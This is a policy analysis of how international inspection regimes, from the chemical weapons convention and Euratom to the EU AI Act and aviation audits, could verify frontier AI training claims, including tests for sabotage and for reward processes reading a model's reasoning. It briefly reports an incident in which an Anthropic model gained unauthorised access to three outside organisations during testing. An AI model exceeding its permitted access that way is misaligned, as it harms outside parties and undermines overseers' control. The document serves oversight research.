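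On arrival, inspectors receive a briefing of up to three hours, and they usually work alongside national escorts. In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, an office of the Commerce Department leads, hosts and escorts the visit. Inspectors may examine relevant records, ask for photographs and interview staff in the presence of government representatives, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and must ask its staff to do it. If the same rule applied to AI, the developer's employees would type in the inspectors' test questions, and the inspectors would need some assurance that the answers came from the right model.

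Inspectors have a weaker right to records at the less dangerous plants. At Schedule 2 sites, the state must provide access to records, as appropriate, to show that nobody has diverted the chemical and that production matches the declaration. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, inspectors see records only if they and the state agree that this would help the inspection. An AI body could not work under the second rule, because records are most of the evidence for claims about training.

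Under managed access, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, letting inspectors choose only a sample of buildings to enter, or limiting chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. If the state withholds full access during an inspection prompted by another state's suspicions, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means.

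The test for presence or absence would work well for AI. Inspectors could run an agreed program on the logs to check whether any scoring process had received the model's written reasoning, without displaying the reward settings. Another permitted measure, "logging off of computer systems", does not work there. In a chemical plant, the screens may show a recipe unrelated to weapons, and inspectors can still look at the pipes after the computers are logged off, but an AI laboratory has little to inspect except what is on the computers.

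Within 10 days, the inspectors write a confidential report containing only facts relevant to compliance, including how well the state cooperated. The state can add comments. If something remains unclear, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state to explain. If the doubts persist or the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. Other member states don't receive the inspected company's files.

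### How much inspection there is

Inspectors carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states between April 1997 and August 2025, about 170 a year, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 states in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Director-General also warns that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states may prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan.

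These numbers are good evidence that private companies can tolerate international inspection, and that governments with very different legal systems can make them accept it. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions only six missions that year to take and analyse samples, so most inspections depended on observation, interviews and documents. In 2025, 70% of inspections were also limited to one day unless the state agreed to an extension. A day would be far too short to read the logs of a frontier training run.

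### The American conditions

The US Senate approved the convention in 1997 with 28 conditions, and Congress wrote several of them into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the act lets the government require declarations and on-site access from chemical companies and other private entities. It also limits inspections in three ways that matter for AI.

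The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, so the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. They do not need evidence of wrongdoing, but they must show that they chose the site under reasonable, neutral rules. For a challenge inspection requested by another member, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Once a judge has issued the warrant, anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspection commits an offence, and knowing violations carry fines and up to a year in prison.

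An AI act could adopt the administrative warrant almost unchanged if it also required the developer to preserve its logs while the judge considered the application. Probable cause would be a much greater obstacle, because a foreign government's suspicion that a company trained its model badly is rarely evidence of a crime, and training a model badly may not be a crime at all. Congress could help by making it an offence to give the body a false declaration, but a judge would still require evidence that the declaration was false before allowing inspectors to search.

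The act also lets the president deny any inspection that he or she judges may threaten national security. The convention contains no such power. During a challenge inspection, it lets a state take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Critics of the act warned that other states would claim the same exemption. The exemption has done little visible harm in the chemical industry, where most plants hold no military secrets and challenge inspections have gone unused. With AI, a president could plausibly cite national security to block inspection of almost any frontier model, since the armed forces and intelligence agencies may use it and a foreign rival would benefit from its weights. A similar clause would give State A much the same freedom that nuclear-weapon states have under their voluntary offers.

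The third limit forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The convention normally allows the OPCW to have samples analysed in at least two of its designated laboratories, although at Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants this already requires the state's agreement. For model weights, a similar ban would be reasonable and perhaps essential, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Inspectors can test the model where it is, but they need to trust the computers they test it on. The chemical convention lets inspectors bring approved equipment, which the state may check on arrival, and an AI body would need the same right for its own software and some of its machines. A ban on removing logs would hinder inspectors more, because a small team could not read millions of transcripts during a short visit. It would need either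 much longer visits or a secure office in State A where analysis could continue.

### Company data and leaks

The convention's Confidentiality Annex, which has the same legal force as its articles, treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The Director-General can also classify information if disclosure might damage that state or the convention. The OPCW uses three levels of classification (restricted, protected and highly protected), and staff may see a document only if their work requires it. Where possible, staff store data in a form that does not identify the plant, and some sensitive documents stay locked up at the site. The OPCW tells the state at least 30 days in advance which employees will gain access to confidential information about it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

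The Director-General must investigate a leak if there is enough evidence of a breach or if a member alleges one. He or she can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes that involve both a state and the organisation. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, and companies have no right to bring a complaint. The American act partly makes up for this by letting companies sue the US government if an inspector's actions deprive them of their property, which can include trade secrets.

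Compensation would be a poor remedy for an AI developer whose weights had leaked. The company would lose its advantage over competitors, and people who would misuse a dangerous model might gain access to it, which a court could not undo. Theft is a real risk. The OPCW said in March 2026 that it faced targeted cyberattacks seeking its confidential information, and that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous autumn. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target. The safest plan would be for the inspectorate to hold no weights and very few logs, as the annex's preference for leaving documents at the site already suggests.

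### The failed biological weapons protocol

The chemical industry mostly accepted inspection, and American manufacturers helped shape the rules. The drug industry did not accept it, and its case may be closer to AI's. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union exploited this to run an enormous secret programme while a party to the treaty. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and inspections. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text in March 2001.

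The protocol would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities that worked with dangerous microbes or could produce them in quantity. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected facilities from among those declared. It would have given about two weeks' notice and taken no samples, and the host state would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also have asked for clarification of doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

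Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia, ran trial inspections of biological facilities during the 1990s. The British trials suggested that inspectors could learn much from interviews, observation and records, and that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Sampling was more difficult. The trials were a fair test of whether an honest company could host inspectors safely. Because the hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide, however, the trials could not show whether inspectors would expose a dishonest company.

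In 1994, under an arrangement between the United States, Britain and Russia, Russian officials visited sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, partly to look for evidence of a secret American biological weapons programme. The American drug industry's trade association accepted that inspectors might investigate a well-founded suspicion, but it opposed routine visits. It feared that visitors would steal trade secrets and that a mistaken report might permanently damage an innocent plant's reputation. It also worried about inspectors taking samples. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that makes a drug efficiently, and a thief needs only a few living cells to grow more of it. AI developers face a similar risk, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights.

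The US government rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make it easier to catch cheats, because a weapons programme can be small and can use the same equipment as a brewery or vaccine plant. He also argued that it would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk, and that no redrafting could solve these problems. The other states did not go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed that summer.

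Supporters replied that nobody had promised certain detection. They argued that declarations and visits would show governments what normal activity looked like, make a secret programme harder to run and provide a fair way to settle suspicions. Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, British specialists who had followed the talks closely, thought the American decision was a serious mistake. Drug plants already admitted government safety inspectors, and chemical companies had been subject to OPCW inspections for four years. Supporters also pointed out that the visits were weak partly because the United States had wanted them to be.

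The supporters were right that imperfect inspection can be worth having, but they had no good answer to the two American objections taken together. Stronger visits would have caught more cheats but also exposed more secrets, so no change to the text could meet both objections. AI negotiators face the same difficulty, because the reward settings and transcripts that would settle a dispute about training are among the things developers most want to hide. But they have two advantages. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a fermenter. It also leaves a detailed digital record that a program can search to report a single answer, which nobody could do with a sample of microbes.

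### What American law already allows

An act implementing an AI treaty would have to build on existing powers, which in the United States are scattered. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, that made developers report very large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 1950 law allows the government to inspect records and premises, but only to administer that law, and Congress must renew its main powers periodically. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports and can demand documents when it investigates deceptive claims, so it might obtain logs that contradicted a developer's public statement about safety. These powers let the government ask questions once it has a reason to, and fall well short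 of a programme of regular inspection.

California has gone further with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This second duty covers even models that the public has never seen. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may remove trade secrets from their published documents, but must keep the full versions for five years.

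SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some of the safety claims that an international body would check already have legal consequences. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify their claims. So far, disclosure is much better developed than verification. The law gives officials no standing right to enter a laboratory, query a private model or read training logs, although the attorney general could demand records while investigating a suspected violation.

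Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and that the federal government was still working on comparable questions in November 2026. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. None of these states can carry out a treaty, because the Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government. Congress would have to pass the implementing act, but it could borrow California's definitions and its rule on keeping unredacted documents. The act would also need an exemption from export controls so that a developer did not break one federal law by obeying another.

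### What Chinese law already allows

Chinese officials have broader powers on paper. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulators can inspect a provider and require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give technical assistance, and officials must keep any business secrets they learn confidential. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

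These rules mostly cover services for the public in China, and regulators have paid particular attention to political content. The measures do not apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they leave out many of the private models an international body would want to see. The government may have other ways to get information about those models, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, but foreign inspectors would not necessarily get access to it. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese company is unlikely to open its logs to an international inspectorate without permission, whether or not that law applies.

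The United States would therefore need to create a general power to inspect, while China would need to make clear that its existing power covers unreleased models. Both would need to authorise foreign inspectors and require developers to preserve their logs. An American developer could challenge an inspection in court and perhaps delay it for months. A Chinese developer would have little prospect of resisting a government that wanted to comply, but if the government did not want to comply, foreign inspectors could not count on a Chinese court to overrule it. Each side could reasonably suspect that the other could avoid inspections more easily.

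### When the developer refuses

Suppose State A has joined an AI treaty modelled on the chemical convention and has passed a complete implementing act. Its developer had to declare the disputed model when training began and has lodged fingerprints of its logs. The body selects the model for a routine inspection and notifies State A's National Authority, which informs the company. Inspectors check that the logs match the fingerprints, then run an agreed program to check whether any scoring process could access the model's written reasoning. They also examine a random sample of log entries by hand in case the program missed something. At the developer's offices, they read the evaluation records, including those of failed runs, and watch employees repeat some of the sabotage tests. State B receives the body's finding if the treaty allows it, but does not receive any of the logs.

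The developer might refuse to show its reward settings. If State A follows the American approach, its officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant and explain the neutral rule by which the body chose this model. The judge will probably grant it, and further refusal becomes an offence. A company with billions in revenue would pay a $1 million fine to protect a valuable training method, so the act would need penalties that grow with revenue, criminal liability for managers or a power to stop the company from releasing the model.

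If the body had instead acted on State B's accusation, the same judge would require probable cause. State B has only doubts, so without a whistleblower or a leaked document the application would probably fail. Under American rules, inspectors would therefore have a better chance of seeing the logs if they had picked the model at random than if a government had a particular reason to distrust it. The treaty could avoid this by making inspection routine for every declared frontier model. That would be impractical for thousands of chemical plants but perhaps manageable for a few dozen models, and no state would have to accuse another to have a model inspected.

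State A might also take the developer's side. Its government could decline to seek a warrant, or its president could rule that the inspection threatened national security. The inspectors could then report that State A had not cooperated, which would give State B evidence of obstruction but not of what was in the logs. They could not enforce the developer's duties themselves, because the developer owes those duties only to State A.

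## International bodies with direct powers over companies

A supranational body can enforce a developer's duties itself because its decisions bind companies without further national law. States create it by treaty, as they would a treaty inspectorate, but give it more authority. It can order a company to produce a file and penalise it for refusing, whereas the OPCW can only address governments. The company can appeal to an international court.

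The European Union has gone furthest in giving an international body direct powers over companies. Its regulations, unlike its directives, take effect in every member state without any national act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has direct powers over nuclear plants and, since August 2026, over the developers of AI models.

### Euratom inspections

The European Commission's powers over nuclear material come from the 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same 27 members, Commission and Court of Justice. The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use.

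The treaty places duties on plant operators as well as on states. Under Article 78, anyone who operates a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must describe its basic technical features to the Commission. Article 79 requires operators to keep records that account for the material and to produce them on request. They report to the Commission and only have to tell their own government that they have done so.

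Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves the nuclear material. The wording is almost the same as in the IAEA Statute, but Euratom's rule covers civilian material in every member state, whether or not the state has asked for inspections. The Commission must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment on its territory. The government can send escorts, but they may not delay the visit.

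If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. Access still depends on the member state's officials, but once the order is issued, they cannot lawfully take the company's side.

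Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lists the sanctions for companies in order of severity: a warning, the loss of financial or technical assistance, up to four months under outside administrators, and the loss of nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, ANF Lingen, under administration after it mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States, and the Court upheld the decision. The last sanction would stop a plant from operating, and the nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to stop using its large data centres. Such an order would probably deter the company more than a fine.

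Inspectors with a legal right of entry may still be unable to check what is inside. At Sellafield in Britain, intense radiation and murky water prevented Euratom's inspectors from properly verifying the material in an old storage pond, and in 2004 the Commission ordered the British government to produce a plan for dealing with it. Badly organised training logs could similarly prevent an AI inspector with full legal access from checking a developer's claims.

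Euratom and the IAEA inspect many of the same plants. Under an agreement signed in 1973, operators report to the European Commission, which passes their accounts of nuclear material to the IAEA. Since 1992 the two bodies have shared equipment and divided some of the work. The IAEA must still reach its own conclusions, which gives states outside Europe a reason to believe the results even if they don't trust Europeans to inspect one another.

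Euratom can also inspect more nuclear material in France than the IAEA can. It covers all French civilian material, while the IAEA is limited to the plants in France's voluntary offer. The Euratom Treaty exempts material that a state is processing for military use or storing at a military site. Britain was in the same position until it left Euratom in 2020. Euratom's inspections there ended with that year's transition period, and Britain had to set up its own inspectorate and make a new agreement with the IAEA. Direct powers over a country's companies therefore depend on that country remaining a member.

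### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it binds developers without national implementing laws. The European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose AI models through the AI Office. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. Developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

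Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to the model, or by other technical means, including source code.

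A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, allows evaluators white-box access. The English text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, lists access to the model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it. According to the version in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators can also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model, and can have all the access that the developer's employees have, or more. The developer may not impose restrictions that substantially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for a dishonest developer to recognise the tests and prepare for them.

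The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It checks whether they share owners, managers, staff or money with a developer, or had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing, but the Commission decides. It can choose experts from a standing list or directly from its Scientific Panel of 60 specialists, whose membership it publishes. The panel includes American and Chinese nationals, so a supranational body can employ experts from states that do not belong to it.

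A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

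### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

Outside experts also take part in the developers' own safety work. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Sidley's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

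Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also promise to give independent evaluators free access for further tests after release, with a similar exception for safer models. The developer chooses the evaluators in both cases, whereas the Commission chooses the experts for an evaluation under Article 92.

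A developer could satisfy the wording of the code by hiring a friendly or inexperienced firm. To prevent this, the AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their skill and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the Office discussed a proposal with 19 organisations in July 2026, and that some of them wanted clearer criteria for financial independence. An international body could use such scores to decide how much to rely on tests that a developer had paid for.

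### Which evidence the powers reach

| Evidence | What the Commission can demand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private model | Queries, source code, weights and access to the hosting infrastructure | The Act may not cover a model that the developer uses only internally |
| Training logs | A description of the data, computing power, training methods and what the model was designed to optimise; further records if needed to judge compliance | Developers have no explicit duty to keep complete logs or every checkpoint |
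| Evaluation records | A detailed account of the tests and their results; further records, including unpublished runs, if needed to judge compliance | The developer finds and hands over the files |

The Commission's powers are strongest for the model and weakest for the logs, because a description of what a developer meant its model to optimise would not reveal an accident like Google's. Under the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission cannot search a developer's offices, as it can in competition cases, so it must rely on the threat of a fine to get honest answers. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, can enter a site and compare the operator's records with the nuclear material.

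The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, does not seem to have weakened these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers to demand information, evaluate models and require changes. Lists of the Commission's powers published in August 2026 still include all three.

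### The first four months

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft and how much access they gave to outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

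The most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission could reject what it was given and demand more, whereas the outside researchers who visited OpenAI's offices had to accept the company's terms.

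By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a spokesperson saying that it had so far only sent requests for information, though formal proceedings could open in December or January. There was no public sign that it had compelled a developer to open a model for evaluation, or that a developer had refused a formal request, so its strongest powers were untested. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a spokesman had publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in September, but a threat is poor evidence of how the Commission would act if a company defied it.

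The AI Office would also need enough staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Lawfare, recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six people could study one model closely, but they would struggle to examine the weights and logs of every leading developer at once.

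### Models never placed on the EU market

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, which has raised the question of whether the Act covers them. The Act generally applies to a model once the developer places it on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

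In the OpenAI case, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal one built for research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act ignores such models. The Act's preamble gives some support to this warning, since it exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that is essential to a product sold in Europe might therefore count as being on the market, even if no customer ever queries it. A model used only for research experiments probably would not count.

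Once a model is on sale, the developer must be able to document how it trained and tested the model, so the Commission can ask about what happened before the release. But if the developer abandons a model or keeps it in the laboratory, the Commission may never be able to ask about it. An international body that copied the Act would therefore miss some of the models that other states worry about most.

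### Whether direct powers give the surest access

The case for a supranational body is that fewer people can refuse it. Members consent in advance, no parliament has to pass an implementing act, and no government can decline to seek a warrant. Euratom is good evidence that such a body can work, since its inspectors have had legal access to private companies' plants for more than six decades, including in a nuclear-weapon state. The AI Act is weaker evidence, because the Commission's rights to model weights are only a few months old.

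Members have to give up a great deal of control in return. Euratom's founders were neighbours already building a common market and a common court, and even they excluded military material from its safeguards. The AI Act similarly excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The United States and China seem very unlikely to let a foreign official give orders to their leading AI companies and a foreign court hear the appeals. The states most willing to accept such a body are probably those with the fewest frontier developers.

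The EU has partly avoided this problem by regulating its market, so it can question an American company that sells to Europeans without the United States joining anything. But the company's staff, computers and logs are mostly in America, where the Commission cannot send inspectors, and the American government may object. In December 2025, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country because of his part in regulating American technology companies.

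A developer can also keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025 because of a different EU law. Apple's eventual release suggests that a large market is hard to give up for long, which limits the threat to leave. But if a developer never planned to sell a model in Europe, it loses no sales there by refusing to open the model to inspection.

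Models with openly published weights are an exception. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency and its research centre are testing Chinese ones. They don't need the developers' permission to do this, but they get only the model, not the training logs or the evaluation records.

Euratom's powers depend on where the nuclear material is, while the AI Act's depend mainly on where the developer sells its model. A body with territorial powers could inspect even a secret model, provided it was in a member state. A body with market powers can question foreign companies, but only about models connected with its market. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring any developer that sells in the union to open all its frontier models to inspection, including unreleased ones. That would reach much further than the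 AI Act and give developers and their home states far more reason to resist.

### State A inside and outside the union

Suppose first that State A belongs to a union with powers over AI like Euratom's powers over nuclear plants. The developer must declare the disputed model because it is training the model in State A, whether or not it plans to sell it. When State B raises its doubts, the body orders the developer to let inspectors query the model, read the reward settings and examine all the evaluation records. If the developer refuses, the body obtains an order from the union's court within days, and State A's officials must enforce it. The inspectors have a very good chance of seeing all three kinds of evidence. State A could defy the court or leave the union, but either would be much more public and have much more serious consequences than failing to apply for a warrant.

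If the union had only the AI Act's powers, State A's membership would help less. The developer has not released the model, so it could argue that the Act does not apply yet. The body could answer that the developer already uses the model for work that is essential to one of its products. The union's court might take years to settle the dispute.

State B may not belong to the union and may suspect union officials of protecting a local company. It would have more reason to trust the result if a wider body could check the union's work and draw its own conclusions, as the IAEA does with Euratom.

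Suppose State A is outside the union. If the developer sells the disputed model in the union, the body can demand the logs and test results, evaluate the model and fine the company for refusing. State A might forbid the company to hand over the logs, in which case it could not obey both governments. The body could then remove the model from the union's market, which would protect customers there but leave State B's question unanswered. If the developer keeps the model in its laboratory and uses it only for research, the body has no power to ask about it. In the current dispute, the model is unreleased and the developer's home state never joined, so direct powers over companies would probably give the inspectors no information about the model.

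## Bodies that check national regulators instead of companies

Under jurisdictional certification, the international body checks whether each state supervises its AI developers properly and does not inspect the developers itself. A state that would never let a foreign body give orders to its AI companies might still let one examine its regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version built around a proposed International AI Organization.

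The organisation would agree minimum standards with national regulators. A state might have to license every company that trains a model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe their data, hardware and training procedures to their own regulator before training began. The organisation would then check that each state had put the standards into law and could enforce them, and certify those that passed.

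Members would punish an uncertified state by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains involved its AI, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues think world trade rules allow this, under exceptions for safety and national security. They also suggest requiring states to pass these trade restrictions into law before they can be certified. A government would then have to change its own law to let an offender off, whereas most treaties rely on members being willing to punish each offender. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow.

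### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues based their design on three bodies that audit governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for flying, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

| Body | Members | What auditors examine | What is published | After a bad result |
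|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 193 states | The aviation regulator's laws, staff, procedures and files | Scores for each state; all members get the details of serious concerns | Other states may restrict the country's airlines |
| IMO | About 175 states | The maritime authority's laws, procedures and records | Anonymous summaries of findings; more if the state agrees | Ports may delay, detain or turn away the country's ships |
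| FATF | About 40 members; some 200 jurisdictions follow its rules | Laws, statistics and past cases; interviews with officials and banks | Full reports and two lists of failing countries | Banks and governments apply extra checks or restrictions |

An aviation audit starts with a self-assessment. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority explains that the state answers the auditors' standard questions online, and later files plans and evidence for correcting any faults they find. Its score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Some questions cover whether the state has suitable laws and trained inspectors, and others whether it uses them. Between audits, ICAO can send a mandatory information request, and a state that fails to answer properly can receive an adverse finding for that alone. An AI body would need the same rule to stop governments from protecting their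 scores by not answering.

ICAO requires states to be able to audit airlines but does not audit airlines itself. One of the standards reproduced in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* requires national law to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. An equivalent standard for AI would require each state's law to give its own inspectors access to private models, training logs and evaluation records.

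The results for 2022 to 2024 show why auditors have to check more than a state's laws. States scored 69% on average, but only 63% for monitoring the companies they had licensed and 57% for resolving the safety problems they had found. States can also delay these checks. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and follow-up checks in those three years and postponed ten at the states' request.

When a national regulator gets a bad result, its country's airlines can face limits on flights abroad, as Thailand's did. In 2015 ICAO's auditors raised a "significant safety concern" about Thailand, which means that a regulator is letting licence-holders operate below minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand the same year. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reports that the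 FAA cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods. The downgrade barred Thai airlines from starting or expanding services to the United States. *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*, from Thailand's Public Relations Department, indicates that the rating also held back flights to countries that follow the American assessment, such as South Korea and Japan.

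Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until April 2025. The final reassessment produced 36 findings for the regulator to correct, according to the Thai regulator's statement *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (CAAT, 2025). The case is good evidence that losing access to a market makes a government take its regulator's faults seriously. It also shows that the penalty can last for years and fall on every airline in the country, including well-run ones.

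A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and some choose one with lax supervision. AI developers may also come to seek out lax regulators. The IMO has audited all its members since 2016, and port officials also inspect foreign ships and detain the dangerous ones. A country that imported AI could similarly test a foreign model before allowing its sale. However, tests of a finished model reveal little about its training, whereas port inspectors can see defects such as a cracked hull.

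The FATF gives each country two sets of ratings, one for how well its laws match 40 recommendations and the other for how far it achieves 11 practical outcomes. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012, but they caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. An AI body could similarly give State A one rating for whether its law covers training logs and another for whether its regulator has read any.

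### The securities regulators' memorandum

Unlike these audits, an agreement among financial regulators gives foreign governments access to private companies' records. An agency investigating insider trading often needs to know who controls a bank or brokerage account in another country, and bank secrecy laws used to obstruct this. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the agencies that police stock markets, drew up a multilateral memorandum under which regulators obtain these account records for one another.

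A regulator can sign only after showing that it has the legal power to obtain the records and pass them abroad. It answers a detailed questionnaire, citing the law behind each power, and experts from other regulators check its answers. Many applicants have failed at first. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct* reported that in 2010, 67 jurisdictions had qualified and another 43 had been through the process but still had legal obstacles to remove. In the same period, A-Team Insight reported that two regulators had qualified after closing gaps in their powers.

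The memorandum covers records of share transactions, bank and brokerage accounts, and the real owners behind them. Domestic secrecy laws must not prevent a signatory from handing these over. According to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC, an enhanced version from 2017 adds auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, and the power to compel people to attend interviews.

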